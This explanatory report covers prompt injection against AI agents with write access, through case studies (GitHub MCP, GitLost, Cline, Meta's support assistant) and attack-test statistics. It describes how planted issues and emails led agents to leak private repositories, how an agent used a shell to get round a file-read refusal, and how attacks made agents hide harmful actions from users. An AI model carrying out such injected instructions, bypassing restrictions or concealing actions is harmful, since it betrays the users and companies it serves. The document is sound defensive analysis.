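The second column applies only if someone notices the change in time. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers an altered record after 40, it may have no clean copy left. Even a quick repair may not undo the effects of the change. For example, restoring a supplier's correct bank account doesn't recover payments already sent to the false one.

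An action can also disclose information that undoing the action won't take back. A user can delete a public comment in seconds, but anyone who has read it still has the information. Even a message to the user's own inbox can disclose data, as with Microsoft's Copilot Cowork.

Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, seem to be rare in practice. In a study of nearly one million tool calls, Anthropic put them at 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls. About 80% of calls came from agents with a safeguard such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. However, these figures describe ordinary use, while an attacker will look for an agent that can take irreversible actions and needs it to take only one.

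### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents get write access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 (Nuri, 2025, *MCP Tool Annotations*). Willison reports that MCP now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic founded with Block and OpenAI under the Linux Foundation.

Before MCP, a developer who wanted to connect an assistant to a service typically had to write code for that pair. With MCP, the service's developer writes a server, a program that lists the available tools and the inputs each one accepts. The user's application connects to the server and shows the list to the model. When the model calls a tool, the application passes the call to the server, which carries it out and returns the result. Any application that supports the protocol can use the same server. Users therefore often decide what an agent can change, by adding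 servers that the application's developer has never reviewed.

Since March 2025, the protocol has let servers attach four basic hints about what each tool might do, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the project's blog. The hints indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a second identical call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. If the server provides no hints, the application should assume that the tool makes destructive changes, isn't safe to call twice and reaches outside systems. Applications can use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

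The server supplies these hints, and a hostile server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only. The specification therefore requires applications to treat hints as untrusted unless they already trust the server.

Even accurate hints can be misleading about the risk. The protocol contrasts "destructive" changes with additive ones. A payment arguably only adds a transaction, and an email only adds a message, so a server could truthfully mark both tools as non-destructive, even though neither action is easy to undo. A Model Context Protocol (2026) page from the same month describes a proposed "reversible" hint to distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently. Another proposed hint would identify tools that can send data out of the system.

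### The 2025 GitHub case

A demonstration in May 2025 made GitHub's MCP tools, which Willison used to illustrate the lethal trifecta, known as a security problem. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who had a public code repository, where anyone could file an issue, and several private ones. The user had connected GitHub's server to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the server worked through the user's account, so the agent could read everything the user could.

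In a demonstration with repositories that researchers had set up, the user asked the agent to look at the open issues in a public repository, and one of them contained an injection. The agent then collected private information, including the names of private repositories, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. It published this information in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that anyone could read.

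This pull request was public, so opening it was enough to disclose the data. Pull requests look like one of the safer kinds of write access because the owner can reject the proposed change, but the owner can do that only after the request has been opened.

By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring individual actions. The attack worked on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, despite its safety training.

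The server's code worked as designed, so GitHub could not solve the problem with a patch to the server alone. Invariant Labs recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, and gives an example of a rule that allows only one repository per session. Under that rule, the agent could not have opened a private repository after reading the public issue. (The company sells software that enforces such rules, but a developer can apply the same principle without it.)

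In August 2025, GitHub's server began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access credentials (GitHub, 2025). This closes a common route for stealing credentials, but it probably would not have stopped the demonstration, since a salary or a plan to move abroad doesn't look like a credential.

### GitLost

In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed a similar weakness, which it named GitLost, in GitHub Agentic Workflows. These workflows let a team describe a job in ordinary language and have an agent do it when something happens in a repository. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow Noma tested started automatically when an issue was assigned, whereas the user in the 2025 case had asked the agent to read the issues. The workflow could read the organisation's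 private repositories and post public comments.

Noma's researchers filed a public issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. The agent copied a file from a private repository into a public comment, despite GitHub's safeguards against this. An attacker would have needed no password or programming skill. Like Invariant Labs' case, this was a demonstration.

Reports differ on how to fix it. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that no code fix exists and that Noma proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories, which GitHub had not added when the article appeared. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* treats the case as a configuration error. Both accounts can be right. GitHub can't guarantee that a model will ignore planted text, but the agent would have had no private file to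 post if this team had given it a key to the public repository only.

### How one permission becomes many

A tool that writes a report to one folder is easy to assess. A shell can write the same report, but because it runs whatever commands it receives, it may also be able to delete other files, install programs or contact outside servers. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* therefore advises developers to build a specific file-writing tool when the application only needs to write files.

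An agent can also use a shell to get around restrictions on its other tools. Willison discusses a November 2025 demonstration against Antigravity, Google's coding application. Antigravity's file-reading tools refused to open a file containing credentials, so the agent read it through the shell. A check of only the file-reading tools would have wrongly suggested that the agent couldn't access the credentials.

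Broad credentials create a similar problem. OWASP describes a tool that is meant only to read a database but logs in with an account that can also insert, change and delete records. The database enforces the account's permissions regardless of the tool's purpose, so a flaw in the tool could allow it to modify those records.

An attack on users of the coding assistant Cline in February 2026 shows how far an agent's write access can extend. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the company had added an agent in December 2025 to sort issues filed on GitHub. Any GitHub user could trigger the agent by filing an issue, and it could run shell commands. On GitHub, it could read the code and edit issues but could not change the code. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the automated process that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who got the agent to run code could tamper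 with those files and use them to reach the credentials for publishing new versions.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline did not act on the report until Khan published it on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. Eight days later, someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. According to the AI Incident Database, Khan said that he tested the flaw only on a copy of the repository and that someone else was responsible.

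Unlike the two GitHub demonstrations, this attack had victims. For about eight hours, anyone who installed the altered version also got OpenClaw, another AI agent program, without asking for it. The damage was small, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline found no malicious code or theft of user data. But the same access could have delivered much more harmful software. The attack also affected people who had no connection with the issue-sorting agent and had only installed Cline's tool.

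Cline does not trace exactly how the attacker obtained the token, so prompt injection is the probable but unproven route. Either way, a stolen credential can still work after the developer fixes the flaw that exposed it.

Cline no longer uses AI to sort issues and says any future automation will be read-only, without a shell. The company said that giving such an agent a shell was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It also stopped using shared temporary files in processes that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific run of the release process.

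### When one agent's output becomes another's input

The temporary files in the Cline case were dangerous because another process trusted them. The same can happen with ordinary business records. Suppose one agent reads suppliers' emails and updates their details in the company's records, while another uses those details to pay invoices. A forged email may lead the first agent to enter a new bank account. The second agent sees only the company's records, which don't show that the account came from an outside email.

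A developer who reviewed the two agents separately could easily miss this, because the first can't move money and the second seems to read only internal data. Together, they connect an outsider's email to a payment. In Costa and colleagues' labeling scheme, the new record should keep the email's label, U (untrusted). If the database stores only the account number, the label is lost and the second agent treats the number as trusted.

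A shared file can carry an injection into later runs, as an agent's own memory can. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes research from Forcepoint X-Labs, published in August 2026, on hidden web text. An agent can store this text as a fact and trust it in unrelated tasks weeks later. Deleting the original page would not remove the stored copy. Someone would have to find every record the agent wrote after reading the page, and every record that other agents derived from those.

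Besides storing each entry's source, a developer can keep agents from editing fields that other programs treat as verified. An agent can still record a supplier's claim that it has changed banks, as long as the payment program doesn't use that claim to decide which account to pay.

### Excessive agency

OWASP's standard name for giving an LLM application more power than its task needs is excessive agency. OWASP defines it as the weakness that allows damaging actions to follow from a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever caused that output. It divides the causes into three:

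- Excessive functionality: the tools include functions the task doesn't need.
- Excessive permissions: the account behind a tool can do more than the task needs.
- Excessive autonomy: the application takes high-impact actions without independent verification or approval.

OWASP uses "autonomy" more narrowly than NVIDIA does, to mean that an application can take important actions without anyone checking them. NVIDIA's scale measures how freely the model chooses its next step. A fixed pipeline that pays invoices without a check therefore has excessive autonomy in OWASP's sense, although its model chooses no steps.

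OWASP illustrates the causes with an assistant that only needs to summarise a user's email but can also send messages, which leaves it open to the same attack as Meta's Email-Bot. The developer could use a tool that can't send messages, log in to the mail service with read-only access, or require the user to press "send". The mail service enforces the read-only restriction, so it holds even if the tool has a flaw. Limiting how many messages the assistant can send per hour would reduce the damage, but OWASP doesn't count that as prevention.

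Meiri (2026) confirms in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that the 2026 edition keeps the same three causes. The edition moves excessive agency from sixth place to third, while prompt injection remains first. OWASP (2026) says it tested practitioners' judgement against thousands of real incidents for this edition. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Both supported a higher place for excessive agency.

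They differed sharply on prompt injection, which would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident data alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which well-known attacks draw so much attention that fewer succeed. Classification may also contribute, because one incident can fit several categories. The Cline attack, for example, could count as prompt injection, excessive agency or a software supply chain attack. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what security practitioners should prioritise than of how often each kind of attack happens.

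The concept also covers only "excessive" powers, meaning those an agent doesn't need for its job. Removing such powers would have prevented the leaks in both GitHub demonstrations, and Cline's agent could have sorted issues without a shell. But an agent that pays invoices needs to be able to pay, and that power remains dangerous even when it isn't excessive.

### An invoice agent that can pay and reply

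Suppose the company lets a planning agent handle suppliers' invoices from start to finish. The agent reads incoming mail, finds the purchase order, checks the supplier's details, asks the supplier about any discrepancy and releases the payment. It can read private records and outsiders' text, send messages and move money.

The company can give it these abilities in a broad or a narrow form. The limits below are examples.

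| Ability | Broad version | Narrow version | What an injection might still do in the narrow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Any account, any amount | Only accounts on file, up to $5,000 and never more than the purchase order | Pay a known supplier too early or for goods that never arrived |
| Reply | Any address, with attachments | Only the supplier's address on file, without attachments | Send the supplier a false or confusing message |
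| Look up records | All company correspondence | The supplier's own orders and invoices | Misuse details of that supplier's account |
| Update records | Any field | Suggest changes for a member of staff to verify | Fill the queue with false suggestions |

With the broad version, one hostile invoice could make the agent send a large payment to a stranger or email confidential contracts to a competitor. The payment would be harmful even if the agent could read nothing private, and Willison objects to the Rule of Two because of cases like this. With the narrow version, the same invoice may still mislead the model, but the payment system blocks payments to unknown accounts and the mail system blocks emails to unknown addresses.

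The systems that receive the model's requests have to enforce the limits on what it can do. If the developer relies on instructing the model to pay only known accounts, an injection may still cause it to pay an unknown one. OWASP advises developers to have the receiving system authorise each request rather than let the LLM decide what is allowed.

The limits also depend on one another. "Pay only accounts on file" offers little protection if the agent can edit the file, because an injection could make it add the attacker's account and then pay it, with both steps within its permissions. The company therefore has to prevent the agent from changing the file, or the narrow payment permission becomes almost as broad as the original one.

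A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total either. At $5,000 per payment, 60 payments come to $300,000. If the company adds a daily limit of $20,000 and takes three days to notice a problem, the most it can lose is $60,000. The daily limit doesn't stop the first fraudulent payment, but it lets the company calculate its maximum loss without knowing how often the model follows injected instructions. Willison similarly recommends tying coding agents' credentials to accounts with strict spending limits and no access to live systems.

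## How does the type of user change the exposure?

Suppose the company opened its invoice agent to suppliers through a web portal. A supplier who asks about an unpaid invoice may want to be paid twice or to find out what a competitor charges, while a clerk who asks the same question wants the records to be right.

The type of user affects exposure through three separate questions: could the user be the attacker, whose permissions does the application act with, and is anyone watching when it acts? A clerk's assistant may have a trustworthy user but log in with an account that opens every file in the company, and it may keep working after the clerk goes home. These are typical answers for five kinds of user:

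| User | Could the user be the attacker? | Whose permissions does the application need? | Is anyone watching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous member of the public | Yes, and the company may never identify them | Nobody's, if it gives out only public information | Only the user |
| Logged-in customer | Yes, but the company can trace attempts to an account | The customer's | Only the customer, who may see answers but not tool calls |
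| Employee | Sometimes, but the employer can discipline them | The employee's | Usually the employee |
| Developer with production access | Rarely | The developer's, which include changing live systems | At the start, but perhaps not throughout a long task |
| None (a timer or incoming message starts the agent) | Whoever wrote the message could be | Those of a service account, which belongs to a program and not a person | Nobody, unless someone checks later |

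### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do something they aren't permitted to do themselves. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) recounts the classic example of a compiler that had permission to write statistics to a protected directory, which also held a billing file. A user without access to that directory ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for its debugging output, so the compiler overwrote the file.

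The paper's definition requires that the user lack a privilege the program has, and that the program use that privilege because of a request from the user. The definition doesn't depend on how the program works, so it fits a language model as well as a compiler.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways agents differ from older programs: a model's decisions depend on its prompt and are partly random, authority passes through a chain of people and programs, and the hostile request can arrive inside a document or email. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only authorised reading. The payment system can check which program is calling but not whether a stranger's email led to the call, so it accepts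 the valid credential and pays.

The stranger is the one borrowing the agent's authority here, and the user is the victim. In direct injection, the user borrows it.

David C expects language models to remain confusable, so he advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. He recommends giving a model that processes a party's text no more privileges than that party has, a rule that comes from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

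Let *A* be everything the application's account can do, *U* everything the user may do, and *T* everything the author of the text may do. A hijacked model with a shared account can do anything in *A*. If the application also enforces the user's permissions, the model is limited to *A* ∩ *U*, the actions in both sets. David C's rule limits it further to *A* ∩ *U* ∩ *T*. Under that rule, after reading a supplier's email, the invoice program could look up that supplier's own order but not release a payment, even though the clerk may. The clerk, or a component that hasn't read the email, would have to release it.

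### When the user is the attacker

Users have little reason to attack an assistant that can do only what they can already do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this reasoning to an email assistant with the same access as its user, who "has nothing to gain" from direct injection. They reach a different conclusion about several public chatbots.

A furniture retailer's customer-service chatbot answers questions from company documents and can file returns or cancel orders. If those documents don't include product reviews, outsiders have written none of them, so the main threat is the customer's own message. In a badly built version, a customer might return someone else's order. Customers can also embarrass the company by getting the chatbot to write something insulting and publishing a screenshot. A similar booking assistant might reveal other guests' allergies, or a friend's reservations,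 to a user who asks about them in an otherwise ordinary booking request.

The two medical chatbots have trusted sources. One answers questions using medication leaflets, which the researchers assume are free of injections because the industry is heavily regulated. A hostile user may still get it to discuss a competitor's drug or give advice that isn't in the leaflet, which may be illegal in some countries. The other chatbot passes a patient's symptoms to a database or a doctor and rephrases the reply. The patient could manipulate the rephrasing so that the service seems to have given a false or offensive answer.

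The leaflet chatbot lacks the lethal trifecta because its documents are public and it reads nothing from third parties. But it can speak for the company, which the user can't do, so it can still be a confused deputy.

A hostile user sees each reply at once and can adjust the next attempt, while someone who emails an injection to a stranger's assistant may never learn why it failed. Requiring a login lets the company count a user's attempts and close the account, though it doesn't make the model more resistant.

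### A shared account or the customer's own

Suppose the retailer has 50,000 customers and the chatbot looks up orders through one service account that can open all of them. The developer instructs the model to discuss only the current customer's orders. A customer who gets the model to ignore that instruction may reach the records of 49,999 other people. If the order system instead checks the customer's login and returns only that customer's orders, the same injection reveals nothing the customer couldn't find on the website. NVIDIA says that direct injection typically affects only the attacker's own session, which is true of the second design but not the first.

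*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) describes permissions as a graph. User A is linked to A's calendar but not B's, and the agent has its own links. If a shared account links the agent to both calendars, A can reach B's calendar through the agent. Opening B's calendar for A is a breach, but a filter that examines only the tool call can't distinguish it from opening the calendar for B, which is legitimate.

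Popular toolkits for building agents leave this check to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let the developer choose which tools the model can use, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its account number or amount, is authorised. In his test, LangChain's default code carried out a request from a simulated hijacked model to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker. His own control program, which compared the account with an approved list, blocked the same request. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised attempts in a 40-round test against a model that adapted to its refusals.

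A single approved list would not be enough for the furniture chatbot, because it would have to include every customer's orders. The list would have to depend on which customer is logged in.

Public chatbots may also run on cheaper models, because they handle so many conversations. Mellafe Zuvic reports that when an injection presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task, 12 cost-optimised models attempted it in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. He inferred from price which models companies would use for high-volume work, so the result is only suggestive evidence about real chatbots.

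### The Instagram account takeovers

In 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a video the attackers posted showed one of them asking the assistant to link an account to a new email address. The assistant then sent a password reset code to that address. The attackers briefly defaced the Obama White House account, among others.

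According to Gizmodo, Meta told Maine's attorney general that the breach began on 17 April and affected 20,225 people, and that the company discovered it on 31 May. SecurityWeek notes that the true number may be lower because some of the resets may have come from the accounts' owners.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) says that the AI tool worked as intended, but that a bug in separate code meant the system didn't check that the email address matched the one on the account. If so, the attackers made a request of the kind the tool was built to handle, which is not prompt injection. The system was still a confused deputy, because it used its authority over everyone's accounts for people who had no right to them. A model that resisted every injection would not have prevented this. Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and said it would fix the check before relaunching.

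### How the user affects which property to restrict

Meta's Rule of Two allows an unsupervised agent no more than two of three risky properties. Meta illustrates the rule with three hypothetical agents, and who uses each agent partly explains which property it restricts.

The first is a public travel assistant that searches the web and uses the traveller's private information to make bookings. Meta restricts its outside effects by requiring the traveller to confirm every reservation or payment and by preventing the assistant from visiting web addresses it constructed itself. Confirmation is practical here because the traveller is present and knows which trip they wanted.

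The second agent does research in a web browser. It has to fill out forms and send requests to arbitrary sites, so asking the user to confirm each action would defeat its purpose. Meta instead restricts its access to private data by running the browser in a sandbox where the user isn't logged in to anything. The agent gets little private information beyond the user's request, and the user is told how their data might be shared.

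The third agent writes and runs code across a company's internal systems, including some live ones. Its developers want it to work at scale with few interruptions, so Meta restricts untrusted input. The agent filters its sources by author, and people review material that the filter wrongly excluded. A company can filter its own code this way because it usually knows who wrote it, but filtering web pages by author would be much harder.

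Meta's travel example treats the traveller as someone to protect. If the traveller is the attacker, asking them to confirm is no safeguard, because they will approve the action they tricked the assistant into proposing. The booking system then has to check that the traveller is allowed to take the action, for instance that they are cancelling their own reservation.

### Are internal tools safer?

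Internal tools have fewer hostile users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that if an injection turns up in a company's internal documents, the company can presumably find out which employee was responsible. But an employee's assistant typically has access to more than a customer's chatbot, and it still reads text from outsiders, such as suppliers' emails, job applications and support requests.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a public chatbot faces 1,000 hostile attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $50. The expected loss is $500 a year. Now suppose an internal assistant reads only 10 hostile emails a year, with the same success rate but a loss of $200,000 per successful attack. Its expected loss is $20,000 a year.

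Limiting the assistant to the employee's own permissions doesn't remove this risk. The Hacker News (2025) describes research by the security company AppOmni on Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI agents for office work. By default, these agents run with the privileges of the user who started them, regardless of who wrote the text they read. CyberScoop reports that in AppOmni's tests, users with few privileges could plant instructions in data fields that a more privileged colleague's agent would later process. That agent could then enlist more powerful agents. ServiceNow said that the system worked as intended and updated its documentation. The agents stayed within *A* ∩ *U*, but *U* was what the more privileged colleague could do, not what the person who planted the text could do. AppOmni recommends supervising the agents and separating their duties.

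Many internal agents also have more permissions than their users. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings. In another scenario, an agent that installs security updates has broad write access to company devices. A malicious employee from outside the IT team asks it to install an update and delete the firewall logs, and it does both. The guidance also warns that misuse of a trusted agent can leave legitimate-looking logs, so an employer may not be able to trace an attack easily.

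Internal agents can expose data even without an attacker. In *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, Tangermann (2026) mentions a March report that an in-house Meta agent had exposed sensitive user data to unauthorised people. He doesn't attribute this to prompt injection.

Developers with production access are among the most trusted users, but their agents can do some of the greatest damage. Their coding assistants also read online documentation and third-party code, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn could make an assistant write insecure code, install a malicious package or leak data in a commit (a saved change to the code). Having only internal users is therefore a reason to worry less about direct injection, but it has little bearing on indirect injection.

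### Agents that run with no user present

When a timer or an incoming message starts an agent, there is no user whose permissions could limit what it does. The developer may give it a service account with enough access for every job it could receive.

An outsider has less control over an agent that runs on a timer than over one triggered by incoming email. If the invoice program starts at 2 a.m. each night, an attacker can leave an email for it to find but can't decide when it runs. If every new email starts a run, the sender decides when and how often the program runs, and the email largely takes the place of a user's request. The sender is then in much the same position as an anonymous user of a public chatbot, except that the program may be able to make payments.

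Anyone on GitHub could start Cline's issue-sorting agent by filing an issue. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the altered release of Cline's software to the flaw in that agent, more firmly than Cline's own account does. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate that the release was downloaded about 4,000 times before the company withdrew it. Fewer machines may have been affected than the headline suggests, because one machine can download a package more than once.

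With nobody present, an attack can also continue for longer. If incoming emails trigger 40 runs an hour between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., the program will complete 560 runs before a clerk arrives. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, even when someone is assigned to watch.

The company could let the invoice program read and compare invoices overnight but hold payments and outgoing messages until a clerk has checked them. The delay makes almost no difference for an invoice due in 30 days. An agent that has to block a fraudulent card payment within seconds can't wait for a person to check its actions, so its developer has to rely on narrow permissions instead.

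## What do attack tests show across kinds of agent?

Narrow permissions limit what an attacker can do with a hijacked agent. Attack tests measure how often an attacker can hijack one. Developers and security companies plant hostile text in simulated tasks and count the runs in which the agent carries out the planted instruction. They usually report on four kinds of agent. Tool-use agents call functions, such as an email search or a bank transfer. Coding agents edit files and run commands in a software project. Computer-use agents look at screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard, and browser agents operate web pages.

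In all four, the model chooses its own steps, and most of the tested agents can change something outside the conversation. The tests therefore compare planning agents with each other, not with fixed pipelines or ordinary retrieval systems.

### The latest figures

In OpenAI's October 2026 results, about 0.01% of direct injection attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The August figures for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were about 0.05% and 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

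An application that reads only its user's messages faces direct injection, which OpenAI's models resist far better than the indirect injection that the invoice agent faces through suppliers' emails. OpenAI's figure for indirect injection is an average over its test environments, so it doesn't show which kind of agent did worst. TechRepublic points out that these percentages are shares of test attempts, not the probability of a breach in real use.

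Anthropic gives separate figures for each kind of agent in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes how the company tested the model. Each cell below shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Kind of agent | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
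| Coding | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests were probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. For browser use, Anthropic turned on auto mode, which adds a check on the agent's tool calls. The browser agent's figure without safeguards is for a setup that customers never get, because the product always runs the probes.

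Anthropic has since released newer Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. The November card for Fable 5.2 has a separate section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The two coding rows use the same model and the same 40 scenarios, and differ only in the version of Shade, an automated attacker that refines its attacks by trying them on the test scenarios. Gray Swan, the security company that built Shade, trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate rose sixfold. For Opus 5, it rose from 2.68% to 90.93%.

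Changing the attacker also reversed the models' ranking, with Opus 5 more robust against the first version and Fable 5.1 more robust against the second. A low attack success rate against one attacker is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do against the next. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because real attackers usually can't practise on their target system, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

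### Which model gave the answer?

Much of Fable 5.1's coding result comes from an older model, Opus 4.8. When a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content flags a request to Fable 5.1, the system can have Opus 4.8 answer instead. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it handled. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or on the 2,826 it answered itself against the stronger attacker.

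By the earlier 3/*n* rule for trials without a success, those counts imply that the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 itself is below about 0.8% and 0.1%. These limits may be too low, because the filter had already removed the requests it rated most suspicious, and the remaining attacks may have been easier to resist.

The higher figure is the relevant one for developers who use the product, since the product includes the fallback. The fallback also shows that safeguards can work against each other, because a filter meant to stop people from misusing the model for hacking sent the agent's work to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic is working on this interaction.

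The fallback had the same effect on browser use, where 21 of the 29 successful attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards came after a switch to an older model. It made no visible difference in a third test, which Gray Swan built from attacks that people had submitted in competitions. Attacks succeeded in about 0.06% of the runs that fell back and 0.07% of those that didn't.

### Attempts and scenarios

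The computer-use test shows how two ways of counting can disagree. It has 14 scenarios, and the attacker gets 200 attempts at each, which makes 2,800 attempts. Against Fable 5.1, two attempts succeeded, each in a different scenario. That is 0.07% of attempts and 14% of scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning turned on, five attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, which is 0.18% of attempts and 7% of scenarios. Fable 5.1 looks better by attempts and Opus 5 by scenarios. (Neither lead means much with so few successes, and Anthropic treats the difference in attempts as noise.)

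The rate per attempt is more useful for judging the risk from an attacker who sends one hostile invoice to each of a thousand companies. The rate per scenario is more relevant when an attacker keeps trying against one company until something works. The rate per scenario also depends on how many attempts the testers allowed, so a figure for 10 attempts can't be compared directly with one for 200.

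Comparing the share of attempts that succeed with the share of test environments where an attack succeeds can suggest changes that never happened. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. For the next model, Opus 4.6, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 figures, gives 80.41% without safeguards and 7.43% with them. The second pair appears to count environments rather than attempts, since 119 of 148 environments is 80.41%, so the tenfold difference without safeguards doesn't show that the newer model was ten times easier to hijack.

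Nor can a reader reliably convert one measure into the other with the formula for repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan results for one, ten and 100 attempts against that model. If attempts were independent, the first figure would predict the others:

| Attempts | Predicted from the first attempt | Measured |
|---|---|---|
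| 1 | | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The prediction is nearly right for ten attempts but far too high for 100, probably because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. An attacker quickly succeeds in the easy ones, and further attempts go into scenarios where attacks keep failing. The Fable 5.1 coding test shows the same pattern. In that test, 9.26% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, all 40 scenarios would almost certainly have been broken, but nine withstood 200 attempts each.

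This is mildly good news for a company with one narrow application, which may be one of the resistant cases. But the company would have to test its own application to find out, because it can't learn that from a published average.

All these rates estimate *q*, the probability that the attack works once the hostile text has reached the model. They leave out *p*, the probability that a task brings in any hostile text. In the browser test, for instance, Anthropic chose environments in which the model always encounters the attack. The rates also give little information about the size of the loss, because a success may mean a stolen file or a wrongly archived email. Anthropic judged all the successful browser attacks to be of low severity.

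Another reason to be cautious about the zero for browser use with auto mode is that the attacks were written for an older model, Opus 4.7. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, developed them against that model, and Anthropic reused them on the newer ones. An attacker who could practise against Fable 5.1 with auto mode running might do better. Even without that problem, zero successes in 110 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%.

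### The Gray Swan competition

The largest public comparison of agent types is a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers offered $40,000 in prizes and hid the models' names so that participants couldn't pick a target by reputation.

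The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 for tool use, 15 for coding and eight for computer use. In each, a user had given the agent a harmless task, and the participant controlled one piece of outside text the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a page. The participant tried to make the agent take a specific harmful action related to the task. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the participant uses a marketing message to try to make the assistant mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

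In most scenarios, participants also had to hide the attack from the user. Software first checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored whether the agent's final reply gave any sign of the injection or the action. Dziemian and colleagues added this requirement because users tend to see only the final reply. The record of tool calls might reveal the attack, but it is often too long and complicated for anyone to inspect.

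In a concealed attack, the invoice agent would make a fraudulent payment and then report as usual that all of the month's bills were settled. The clerk would have no reason to call the bank in time to stop the transfer.

Counting an attack as successful only if the agent's reply also conceals it lowers the measured rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the overall attack success rate was 8.5%, which suggests that its reply concealed the attack in about 53% of those cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, the corresponding share was only about 24%, so its replies revealed the attack more often. For a company that loses money whether or not the agent mentions the payment, the rate of harmful actions is more relevant than the overall success rate.

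These are the rates with concealment, by kind of agent:

| Kind of agent | Successful attempts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| Computer use | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% |
| Coding | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% |

Attack success varied much more between models than between kinds of agent. Attacks succeeded about twice as often against tool-use agents as against coding agents, but 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) as against Opus 4.5 (0.5%). More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success (*r* = −0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant.

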